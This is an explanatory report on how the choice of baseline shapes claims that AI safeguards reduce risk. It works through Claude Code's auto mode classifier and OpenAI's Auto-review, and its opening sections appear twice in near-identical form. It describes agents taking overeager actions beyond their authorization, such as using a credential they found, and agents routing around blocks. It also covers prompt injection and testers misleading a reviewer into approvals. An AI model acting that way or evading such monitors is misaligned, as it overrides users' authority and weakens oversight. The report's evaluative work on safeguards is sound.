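# Choosing the baseline when claiming that an AI safeguard reduces risk

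## What a baseline is and how it changes the result

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop or reduce harm, such as a seat belt or a second signature on a large bank transfer. A newer kind is the automatic check on an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Before the agent deletes a file or sends a message, the check inspects the action and either allows or blocks it. People who build, sell or regulate safeguards often state how much risk one removes. Any such figure compares the safeguard with a baseline, meaning what would happen without it. There is usually more than one possible baseline, and the same measured performance can be much better than one and worse than another.

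Suppose a company's AI agent takes 10,000 actions a month and 100 of them are dangerous. A new automatic check stops 85 of those 100. The table compares this result with four baselines, using invented figures.

| Baseline | Dangerous actions missed, out of 100 | How the new check compares, with 15 missed |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 100 | 85% fewer misses |
| Habitual approver | 85 | 82% fewer misses |
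| Careful expert | 5 | Three times as many misses |
| Error-free reviewer | 0 | 15 more misses; no percentage exists |

With no control, nothing checks the actions, so every dangerous one goes ahead. The habitual approver is a person assigned to approve or refuse each action who in practice approves nearly all of them with little review. The careful expert has the skill, time, information and motive to review each action properly. An ideal reviewer exists only in a model. The term can mean an error-free reviewer, who never misses anything, or an always attentive one, who never looks away but can still misjudge what is in view, and the two are easy to confuse. The last row has no percentage because it assumes an error-free reviewer, and calculating one would mean dividing by zero.

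A baseline can also be a product. In the United States, the maker of a new medical device often compares it with a predicate, a device already on the market. An AI developer may similarly compare a new model with its previous model or a competitor's.

### The situation nobody observes

A company that installs the check in June cannot observe what would have happened that June with its old approver. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Write Y(t) for the outcome for one unit (a patient, a pupil, a month of work) under a treatment, and Y(c) for the outcome for the same unit under a control. The effect of the treatment is Y(t) − Y(c). Each unit gets either the treatment or the control, so one of the two terms is always missing. The effect also depends on which control is used as c.

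Some cases seem to let you observe both outcomes. Holland's example is flicking a light switch on and then off, which shows both outcomes only if you assume that the light does not go on and off by itself. Automatic checks are a little like the switch, because an engineer can run two checks on the same recorded actions and count what each one misses. But a replay holds the actions fixed, so it doesn't show whether people would have given the agent different work under a different check. Nor can the same comparison be made with a human reviewer, who cannot see the same action fresh a second time.

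So the missing term has to come from a measurement on other units, from a model, or from an assumption.

Measuring an effect requires a control group. Nobody can observe the effect on one unit, so Holland replaces it with the average effect over a population. Some units get the treatment, others get the control, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the effect. Medicine has the most developed rules for doing this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges drug trials, describes the options in *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). The strongest designs draw both groups from the same population at the same time and assign patients at random. A comparison with earlier patients is weaker, because the two groups may differ in ways that affect the outcome. The FDA calls a comparison with general medical knowledge of how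 patients usually fare "particularly treacherous".

Two of the FDA's points also apply to safeguards. The first is that a trial against a placebo, an inert imitation of the drug, measures the drug's total effect, while a trial against another drug measures only the difference between the two drugs. The second is that two treatments will look alike if neither works. For example, a new check that missed 85 of 100 dangerous actions would perform the same as the habitual approver, and a report could truthfully call it "no worse than human review".

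Some baselines cannot be measured ethically. The FDA generally considers a placebo inappropriate when an existing treatment is known to prevent death or irreversible harm. Similarly, to measure risk with no controls, a company would have to turn off all review for some of its customers and record the harm that followed. In practice, such figures tend to come from test environments, where deleting a file does not harm a customer.

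When there is little data, analysts estimate the baseline with a model. To work out how much AI adds to risks such as cyberattacks, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the risk from attackers who use little or no AI. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each number in the model, and a simulation draws from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible totals. The accuracy of such a baseline depends on the experts' judgment, but readers can see how wide the ranges are.

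People often assume that the baseline's risk is tolerable without measuring it. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe an organisation in which two people score each application from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if the scores differ by too much. The organisation wants an AI system to replace one of the two scorers. Nobody knows whether the old scores were right, so the team treats the human pair as a baseline with tolerable risk and looks only at differences between the two arrangements, such as how consistent each one is. Chen and colleagues say that existing practice is accepted by custom, because it has caused no major failure or because nobody has had a better idea, and that hardly anyone has quantified its errors. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) concede that a "no worse than baseline" argument is logically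 weaker when nobody has certified the baseline.

An analyst who assumes a baseline can also choose one that favors the result they want. Whittington, in *Specifying the Baseline in Benefit Cost Analysis*, criticizes the analyses that US agencies prepare for new regulations on these grounds. An analyst can make a rule look good by forecasting a grim future without it, or bad by forecasting a mild one. Whittington proposes making it standard practice to use several baselines, so that readers can see how much of the result comes from the choice. In the opening example, both figures are calculated correctly, but the seller of the check would presumably advertise the 85%, while a firm that supplies expert reviewers would point to three times as many misses.

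### Expected harm, relative reduction and absolute reduction

Four quantities determine how much harm to expect:

expected harm = number of actions × share that are dangerous × miss rate × loss per miss

The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through. The formula is a version of the one Murray and colleagues use, in which risk is the frequency of a triggering event, times the probability that the whole chain of events follows, times the size of the harm. Here the trigger is a dangerous action, and the chain completes when the check misses it.

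If each miss costs the company $2,000, the new check leaves it with 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.15 × $2,000, or $30,000 of expected harm a month. That is the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguard in place. The same sum gives $200,000 with no control, $170,000 with the habitual approver and $10,000 with the careful expert. Chen and colleagues define marginal risk as the new system's risk minus the baseline's, so the marginal risk of the check is minus $140,000 against the approver and plus $20,000 against the expert. (AI developers use the term in their safety policies too, with baselines of their own.)

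Even without a safeguard, risk depends on the share of actions that are dangerous. For part of *OSGuard* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate a computer, the designers added hazards to tasks that an agent could already complete. Without any guard, the agent finished safely in 62.2% of runs and reached the goal in an unsafe way in the other 37.8%. So a no-control baseline has a miss rate of 100%, but harm is far from certain. Because the designers planted the hazards, the 37.8% can't be applied to ordinary office work, where the share is probably much lower.

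The absolute reduction is the baseline's expected harm minus the safeguard's, in plain units such as dollars or misses per month. The relative reduction divides that difference by the baseline's expected harm. If the number of actions, the dangerous share and the loss per miss are the same in both situations, they cancel, and only the miss rates remain:

relative reduction = 1 − (miss rate with the safeguard ÷ miss rate in the baseline) = 1 − 15/85 ≈ 82%

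Because the frequency and cost of dangerous actions cancel out, a tester can calculate the percentage without knowing either. The percentage can mislead for the same reason. If only one action in 100,000 is dangerous, the check still reduces risk by 82% compared with the habitual approver, but a month's 10,000 actions include only 0.1 dangerous actions on average, and the check saves the company about $140.

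A percentage also depends on whether it is calculated from misses or catches. The new check misses three times as many dangerous actions as the careful expert (15 against 5) and catches 89% as many (85 against 95). I suspect few readers would guess that both figures describe the same two reviewers.

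## What a baseline is and how it changes the result

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop or reduce harm, such as a seat belt or a second signature on a large bank transfer. A newer kind is the automatic check on an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Before the agent deletes a file or sends a message, the check inspects the action and allows or blocks it. People who build, sell or regulate safeguards often state how much risk one of them removes. Any such figure compares the safeguard with a baseline, meaning what would happen without it. There is usually more than one possible baseline, and the same measured performance can be a large improvement over one but worse than another.

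Suppose a company's AI agent takes 10,000 actions a month and 100 of them are dangerous. A new automatic check stops 85 of them and misses 15. The table compares that result with four baselines, using invented figures.

| Baseline | Dangerous actions missed, out of 100 | How the new check compares, with 15 missed |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 100 | 85% fewer misses |
| Habitual approver | 85 | 82% fewer misses |
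| Careful expert | 5 | Three times as many misses |
| Error-free reviewer | 0 | 15 more misses; no percentage exists |

With no control, every dangerous action goes ahead because nothing checks it. The habitual approver is a person whose job is to approve or refuse each action, but who approves nearly all of them with little review. The careful expert has the skill, time, information and motive to review each action properly. An ideal reviewer exists only in a model, and the term has two easily confused meanings. It can mean an error-free reviewer, who never misses anything, or an always attentive one, who never looks away but can still misjudge what is in view. The last row has no percentage because calculating one against an error-free reviewer would mean dividing by zero.

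A baseline can also be a product. In the United States, the maker of a new medical device often compares it with a predicate, a device already on the market. Similarly, an AI developer may compare a new model with its previous model or a competitor's.

### The situation nobody observes

A company that installs the check in June cannot observe what would have happened that month with its old approver. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Y(t) is the outcome for one unit (a patient, a pupil, a month of work) under a treatment, and Y(c) is the outcome for the same unit under a control. The effect of the treatment is Y(t) − Y(c). Each unit gets either the treatment or the control, so one of the two terms is always missing. The effect also depends on which control is used as c.

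In Holland's example, flicking a light switch on and off reveals both outcomes only if we assume that the light does not go on and off by itself. Automatic checks are a little like the switch, because an engineer can run two checks on the same recorded actions and count the misses of each. But a replay holds the actions fixed, so it cannot show whether people would have given the agent different work under a different check. A human reviewer also cannot see the same action fresh a second time.

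So the missing term has to come from a measurement on other units, from a model, or from an assumption.

Measuring an effect requires a control group. Holland replaces the effect on one unit, which nobody can observe, with the average effect over a population. Some units get the treatment, others get the control, and the difference between the two averages estimates the effect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges drug trials, sets out the options for a control group in *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). The strongest designs draw both groups from the same population at the same time and assign patients at random. A comparison with earlier patients is weaker, because the groups may differ in ways that affect the outcome. The FDA calls a comparison with general medical knowledge of how patients usually fare "particularly treacherous".

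Two points from that guide also apply to safeguards. First, a trial that compares a drug with a placebo, an inert imitation of the drug, measures the drug's total effect, whereas a trial that compares it with another drug measures only the difference between the two. Second, two treatments will look alike if neither works. A new check that missed 85 out of 100 dangerous actions would perform exactly as well as the habitual approver, and its seller could truthfully call it "no worse than human review".

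Some baselines are also unethical to measure. The FDA considers a placebo generally inappropriate where an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible harm. A company that wants a clean no-control figure from live use has the same problem, because it would have to switch off all review for some of its customers. A test environment avoids this because no customer's files are at risk, but it is somewhat less realistic.

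When there is little to measure, analysts build a model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI adds to risks such as cyberattacks, using the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI as the baseline. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each number in the model. A simulation then draws from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible totals. Such a baseline is only as good as the experts' judgment, but readers can see how wide the ranges are.

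People often assume that the baseline's risk is tolerable without measuring it. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe an organisation in which two people score each application from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if the scores differ by too much. The organisation wants to replace one of the two scorers with an AI system. Nobody knows whether the old scores were right, so the team treats the human pair as a baseline with tolerable risk and looks only at differences between the old arrangement and the new. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing practice is accepted by custom, because it has caused no major failure or nobody has had a better idea, and that hardly anyone has quantified its errors. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) concede that a "no worse than baseline" argument is logically weaker when nobody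 has formally certified the baseline.

An assumed baseline also lets analysts choose one that gives the result they want. Whittington raises this worry in *Specifying the Baseline in Benefit Cost Analysis*, about the analyses that US agencies prepare for new regulations. An analyst can make a rule look good by forecasting a grim future without it, or bad by forecasting a mild one. Whittington would make it standard practice to use several baselines, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice. In the opening example, the seller of the check would presumably advertise the 85%, while a firm that supplies expert reviewers would point to three times as many misses, and both figures would be arithmetically correct.

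### Expected harm, relative reduction and absolute reduction

Four quantities determine how much harm to expect:

expected harm = number of actions × share that are dangerous × miss rate × loss per miss

The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through. The formula adapts one used by Murray and colleagues, in which risk is the frequency of a triggering event, times the probability that the whole chain of events follows, times the size of the resulting harm. Here the trigger is a dangerous action, and the chain completes when the check misses it.

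If each miss costs the company $2,000, the new check leaves it with 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.15 × $2,000, or $30,000 of expected harm a month. That is the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguard in place. The same sum gives $200,000 with no control, $170,000 with the habitual approver and $10,000 with the careful expert. Chen and colleagues define marginal risk as the new system's risk minus the baseline's, so the marginal risk of the check is minus $140,000 against the approver and plus $20,000 against the expert. (AI developers use the term in their safety policies too, with baselines of their own.)

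Even without a check, risk depends on the share of actions that are dangerous. *OSGuard* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate a computer, includes tasks that an agent could already complete, with hazards added by the designers. Without any guard, the agent finished safely in 62.2% of runs and reached the goal in an unsafe way in the other 37.8%. So a no-control baseline has a miss rate of 100%, but harm is far from certain. Because the designers planted the hazards, the unsafe share is probably much lower in ordinary office work. Guardrails improved the test results only slightly.

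The absolute reduction is the baseline's expected harm minus the safeguard's, in plain units such as dollars or misses per month. The relative reduction divides that difference by the baseline's expected harm. If the number of actions, the dangerous share and the loss per miss are the same in both situations, they cancel, and only the miss rates remain:

relative reduction = 1 − (miss rate with the safeguard ÷ miss rate in the baseline) = 1 − 15/85 ≈ 82%

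Because the frequency and cost of dangerous actions cancel, a tester can calculate the percentage without knowing either. For the same reason, the percentage can mislead. Suppose only one action in 100,000 is dangerous. The check still reduces risk by 82% compared with the habitual approver, but a month's 10,000 actions include an average of 0.1 dangerous actions, so the check saves the company about $140 that month.

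A percentage also depends on whether it counts misses or catches. The new check misses three times as many dangerous actions as the careful expert (15 against 5), but it catches 89% as many (85 against 95).

Absolute reductions can mislead when the companies being compared differ in scale. In a company whose agents take a million actions a month, 1% of them dangerous, a weak check that lowers the miss rate only from 85% to 80% prevents 500 misses a month. The good check in the small company prevents 70, so the weak check looks about seven times as useful, even though 8,000 dangerous actions a month still get past it.

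### When a safeguard increases exposure

The terms in the last formula cancelled because the number of dangerous actions was assumed to stay the same. But exposure, the number of actions, miles, patients or users the risk applies to, often rises because people use things more when they seem safer. For example, an agent that needs a person's approval at every step can do only a limited amount of work. With an automatic check, it can run all night, and its owner may start to trust it with the payroll.

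To find the point at which the new check loses its advantage over the habitual approver, set the two expected harms equal. With the same loss per miss:

dangerous actions with the check × 0.15 = dangerous actions with the approver × 0.85

The break-even ratio of dangerous actions is therefore 85/15, or about 5.7. If the check leads to more than 5.7 times as many dangerous actions, the company suffers more harm than it did with an approver who hardly looked. Compared with no control, the break-even ratio is 100/15, or about 6.7. Compared with the careful expert, it is 5/15, so dangerous actions would have to fall by two-thirds for the check to break even.

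Several smaller changes can multiply to outweigh a factor of 5.7. If the agent takes twice as many actions, and twice the share of them are dangerous because the tasks are more delicate, the company has 60 misses a month, still fewer than 85. If the average loss also rises by half, to $3,000, expected harm reaches $180,000, more than the $170,000 expected with the approver. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) similarly separates the ways AI can help attackers into more attacks, a higher chance of success in each, and larger or better defended victims.

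*AI Safety* (2024) bases a philosophical argument on the last of these changes, the rising loss. A rock climber with good safety gear climbs higher and so has further to fall. Similarly, the paper argues, if a safety measure delays an AI system's first serious failure until the system is more powerful, the failure will be worse. In this report's terms, the loss per miss grows faster than the miss rate shrinks. The argument assumes that the failure will eventually happen and that damage keeps rising with power, so someone who thinks safety measures can prevent the failure altogether has no reason to accept the conclusion. The climbing analogy is imperfect, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges, because every fall above a certain height is fatal, while the damage from AI has no clear maximum according to the paper.

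This calculation should include only the exposure that the safeguard causes. If the company was going to triple the agent's workload anyway, the baseline triples too. This is why Whittington insists that a baseline is a forecast, even when the forecast is that nothing will change. If the agent does six times as much work and the share of dangerous actions stays the same, misses rise from 85 to 90 a month, even though harm per action is still 82% lower. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the additional work, which the harm formula leaves out.

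### Other safeguards and false alarms

So far the check has replaced the approver. The company could also keep both, so that a dangerous action does harm only if both miss it. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) recommends testing AI checks this way, by measuring how much safer the whole system of people and machines becomes when the check is added as an extra layer, accounting for how often the layers fail together.

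If the check and the approver err independently, their miss rates multiply, leaving 0.85 × 0.15, or 12.75 misses out of 100 on average. The reduction credited to each depends on which is counted first. If the check is added first, it removes 85 misses and the approver removes only 2.25 more. If the approver is added first, it removes 15 and the check removes another 72.25. The total is 87.25 either way.

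Assuming independence is generous, because the actions that a careful expert misses are likely to be hard ones, which the check may well miss too. Adding the check removes none of the expert's 5 misses if they are all among the check's 15, and all 5 if the two sets do not overlap. Testing the expert and the check separately cannot show which is true. The FDA describes the corresponding trial for drugs, the add-on study, in which every patient receives the standard treatment and some, chosen at random, also receive the new drug. Such a study can show that the combination works, but it generally succeeds only when the two treatments act through different mechanisms. Unlike drugs, people also react to a new layer of protection. An approver who knows that a machine has already checked an action may review it even less carefully.

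A miss rate means little without a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that a check blocks or flags. A check that blocks every action misses nothing, but it makes the agent useless. If the new check has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it blocks 495 of the month's 9,900 harmless actions along with the 85 dangerous ones, so roughly six blocks in seven are mistakes. The habitual approver blocks almost no harmless actions, and having no control blocks none. The new check therefore has a higher false-alarm rate than either baseline, although it misses far fewer dangerous actions.

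*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* argues that silent omissions matter more than false positives in safety-critical work. That is plausible when dangerous actions are common or very costly. At $20 of lost time each, the 495 false alarms cost the company $9,900 a month, which is worth paying to avoid $140,000 of harm. But where one action in 100,000 is dangerous, the check blocks about 500 harmless actions, at a cost of $10,000, to prevent $140 of harm. Staff who meet that many needless blocks may also find a way around the check, and its measured miss rate would then no longer describe the share of dangerous actions that get through.

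### Three questions and their baselines

People often disagree about whether a safeguard "works" because they are answering different questions. A company may want to know whether to adopt the safeguard, which of several options to choose, or whether the resulting system is safe enough.

For a decision about adoption, the right comparison is with what people actually do now. If the manual prescribes careful expert review but staff approve nearly everything, the baseline is 85 misses, not 5. If careful experts do review every action, replacing them with the check triples the company's misses, however good the check looks compared with no control. If the company plans to add the check to its existing review, the baseline is that review alone, and the result to compare with it is the number of misses when both are used.

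Present practice is too low a bar for choosing between options, because almost anything might beat a habitual approver. The comparison should be with the best available alternative, and what is available depends on limits such as staff time. Suppose the company's expert has time to review 2,000 of the 10,000 actions, picked at random. Those contain 20 dangerous ones, of which the expert catches 19. The other 80 dangerous actions go through unreviewed, so the total is 81 misses. At this staffing level, an expert who misses 5% of the dangerous actions they review is hardly better than the habitual approver. Giving the expert those 2,000 actions and the check the other 8,000 would leave 13 misses, slightly fewer than the check alone. The error-free reviewer is never available, but comparing with one can still show how much room for improvement is left.

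Judging whether the result is safe enough requires a fixed limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For nuclear plants in the UK, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An aircraft that fails half as often as its predecessor can still exceed the aviation limit.

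The answers can conflict. With a limit of 10 missed dangerous actions a month, the new check fails, even though adopting it would remove 82% of the misses that the approver lets through. With a limit of 20 it passes, but a company with careful experts reviewing every action would still be worse off switching to it. The unit of the limit matters too. Unlike a monthly limit, a limit per action, such as aviation's limit per flight-hour, allows total harm to grow with use. If the agent's workload doubles and the check's miss rate stays the same, the check misses 30 dangerous actions a month and exceeds the monthly limit of 20.

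Some regulators use a non-numerical test of acceptability, requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". This test involves comparison with the available alternatives, since someone has to show that no further reduction was practicable. Koessler and colleagues think that risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable for numerical limits to settle decisions alone, and would use the limits to inform decisions instead. Chen and colleagues go further, saying that absolute thresholds are rarely workable in practice, and prefer to measure differences from an existing system. Differences are easier to measure, but they can show that a new check is safe enough only if someone has separately established that the existing system was safe enough.

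## Coding agents: replacing permission prompts with an automatic check

The automatic check in the opening example has a real counterpart in Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Before most file changes and commands, it used to show a permission prompt asking the user to approve or refuse. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model decides instead. By November auto mode was the default for interactive sessions. Over the same months, Anthropic changed its main baseline from having no prompts at all to how people usually answer them.

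### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, describes three steps. In the first, fixed rules immediately allow tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and anything the user has chosen to always allow. Auto mode sets aside the broadest user permissions, such as one that covers every Python command, because a Python command can do almost anything. In the second step, edits to files inside the project go ahead without review because programmers keep earlier versions and can undo changes. In the third, the classifier, the model that replaces the human approver, reviews everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

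The classifier works in two stages. It first decides quickly whether to allow or block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it chooses to block, it then reasons about the action before making a final decision. Anthropic's current documentation describes the same order, with some exceptions, such as a review of edits to protected files.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also strips out whatever the agent's tools return, because a file or web page may contain hostile text. This leaves the classifier with less information. For example, if the agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

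When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually finds another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the permission prompts return, so the human approver is still a fallback.

### Compared with no prompts and with careful review

To measure false alarms, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The classifier blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40. Dangerous actions are rare, so to measure misses Anthropic used 52 real ones it had collected. These were overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized, for example by using a credential it found. The classifier let through 17% of them, or about 9. This figure is imprecise because the sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) from about 9% to 30%.

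Much of that 17% comes from the second stage. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, adding the second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks per 10,000 actions and lets through about one more dangerous action.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or the problem was discovered later. The set cannot be used to estimate how often people miss such actions, since it includes some only because a person caught them and omits any that nobody noticed.

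Anthropic said at the time that whether the classifier's 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the comparison. It described auto mode as a substantial improvement for someone who has turned all prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. Turning all prompts off has a known miss rate of 100%, but nobody had measured the careful reviewer's miss rate. That reviewer would do better than the classifier with a miss rate below 17%, or below 9% if the classifier's true rate is at the bottom of the interval. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also compared auto mode with skipping all permissions, and still recommended running it in isolated environments.

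### The study with 1,053 testers

By August, Anthropic was asking whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing harmful. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

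The testers blocked 143 commands and auto mode blocked 937. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed, so both blocked the same 137 commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

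The testers missed 910 of 1,053 cases (86.4%), and auto mode missed 116 (11.0%). Auto mode had 87% fewer misses than the testers and 89% fewer than there would be with no control. The two reductions are similar because the testers stopped so few cases.

The table also shows how much a human approver adds. With no other check, the testers stop 143 commands, or 13.6 percentage points. With the classifier already in place, they stop only 6 more, or 0.6 points. Adding the classifier to the testers' checks stops another 800, or 76 points. If the testers and classifier had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They caught 6, so those commands were also harder than average for people to catch.

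Testers did worse as sessions went on, a pattern familiar from research on security warnings. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Auto mode blocked dangerous commands at about 5 times the testers' early rate and 18 times their later rate. The choice of baseline makes little difference to the reduction in missed commands, which was 87% compared with testers early in a session and 88% compared with testers after 50 or more prompts.

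Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for the testers or for auto mode. A tester who approves nearly everything would presumably have had a low one. Anthropic also did not report how many different commands the 1,053 prompts contained. If the vendor reused a small set, the results depend heavily on that set, and the large number of testers makes auto mode's 89% look more precise than it is.

The 11% miss rate is also not evidence that auto mode had improved since March. The March actions were real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, while the August commands were planted and clearly dangerous. In any case, 11% lies inside the March interval.

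### How well the testers represent users

The testers were not working in their own codebases, so they had no files to lose and knew less about what was normal in the project. This probably made them less careful than an owner would be, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The commands were obvious, which should have helped anyone who read them, so a miss rate of 86% suggests that most testers were hardly reading. The study had no group of careful experts with the time and motive to examine every prompt, so it did not test Anthropic's March statement about careful review.

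*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, offers some evidence that developers outside the study also approve actions out of habit. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than the others. The developers volunteered for the survey and described their own behavior. Their answers make habitual approval plausible, but the survey didn't measure how many dangerous commands developers miss, and often approving at least one type of action without close review doesn't imply missing 86% of them.

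As further evidence, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure is not a miss rate (the share of dangerous prompts that users approve), because it covers all prompts and most are harmless. Suppose that 10 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous. A reviewer who rejects 30 prompts approves 97%, whether those 30 include all of the dangerous ones or none of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they can push back when they read something, but people reject plans for many reasons other than danger.

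Many real users see no prompt at all. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses prompts. If those sessions have a miss rate of 100% and users in the rest behave like the testers, the miss rate for the mixture is:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 86.4% = 89.8%

This assumes that dangerous actions are spread evenly across sessions, that users stay in the mode they started in, and that nobody in a bypassed session notices trouble and stops the agent. The last assumption may be too pessimistic, since experienced users interrupt the agent more often, even though they also approve more actions automatically. On the other hand, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands skip the prompt, which would raise the miss rate in the other 75% of sessions. Earlier Anthropic data shows a similar mix of sessions. According to The Decoder's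 *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave the agent more autonomy.

The exact mixture hardly affects the comparison. Even if everyone who saw a prompt had caught every dangerous command, the bypassed sessions alone would make the miss rate 25%, more than twice auto mode's 11%.

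Users who had already chosen another starting mode kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch, so nothing changed for those who had turned prompts off and left them off. The new default automatically moved mostly people who were still answering prompts, so their baseline is manual approval. That group includes any careful reviewers who had never touched the setting, and the March warning still applies to them. Anthropic continues to recommend that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that customers depend on.

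### How much more use would cancel the benefit

As in the opening example, auto mode could lead people to use the agent more. The break-even ratio, at which the extra dangerous actions would cancel the benefit, is 910/116, or about 7.8, if the baseline is users who answer prompts like the testers. It is about 8.2 if the baseline is the mixture.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports a figure that looks larger than that, with Claude now working nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This figure measures the time between interruptions, not the amount of work, so an agent that does the same day's work with a ninth of the interruptions has the same exposure as before.

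A better guide is that auto mode users at business customers that adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). If dangerous actions also rose by 25%, the 116 misses would become 145, still 84% fewer than 910. Auto mode may have caused only part of the 25%, because people who adopt new tools may produce more pull requests anyway.

Pull requests leave out some of the new work, though. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck about running three or four sessions at once and leaving an agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. Suppose that someone goes from one session to four, and that the share of actions that are dangerous doubles because nobody is there to steer. There would then be eight times as many dangerous actions, just past the break-even point. The loss from each miss may also rise, since an unattended agent can build on a mistake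 for hours. Neither published figure measures the number of dangerous actions, which the calculation needs.

This calculation should include only growth that auto mode causes. Anthropic also reports that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as in late 2025, but much of that growth would presumably have happened with permission prompts too.

In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for several of its plans. The published data covers only Claude Code. People who use an agent to handle email may read prompts more carefully or less carefully than programmers do, and Anthropic has not published a baseline miss rate for them.

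### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI added a similar check, Auto-review, to its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands but has no access to the network. It needs approval only for actions outside the sandbox, and with Auto-review a separate agent decides whether to approve them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one example from OpenAI's own use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, the other 720 would each have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer route in 4 of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

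The reviewer approved 99.1% of escalated requests, more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. Neither rate alone shows how many dangerous requests the reviewer or the users let through. OpenAI presents the 99.1% as a measure of usability, calculated on requests that users had approved, so a refusal counts as friction even when the user was wrong to approve.

OpenAI tested safety on synthetic cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections, in which an attacker plants text in a file or web page to take control of the agent. The 99.3% figure covers three kinds of attack, and it drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. These are large reductions compared with Codex's Full Access mode, which has no reviewer.

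OpenAI's case against manual approval has less evidence behind it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that tired users approve commands they do not fully understand. This is plausible, but they do not report how many dangerous requests people catch. Without that figure, we cannot calculate how much Auto-review reduces risk compared with a human approver. Anthropic's tester study, whatever its faults, does provide that figure for auto mode.

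Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate on synthetic overeager actions does not show that it is better than auto mode, which missed 17% of real ones, because the test cases differ and the two checks receive different information. According to OpenAI's documentation, its reviewer usually receives the results of earlier tool calls, which Anthropic withholds from auto mode's classifier. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it is never shown what the agent does inside the sandbox.

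### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

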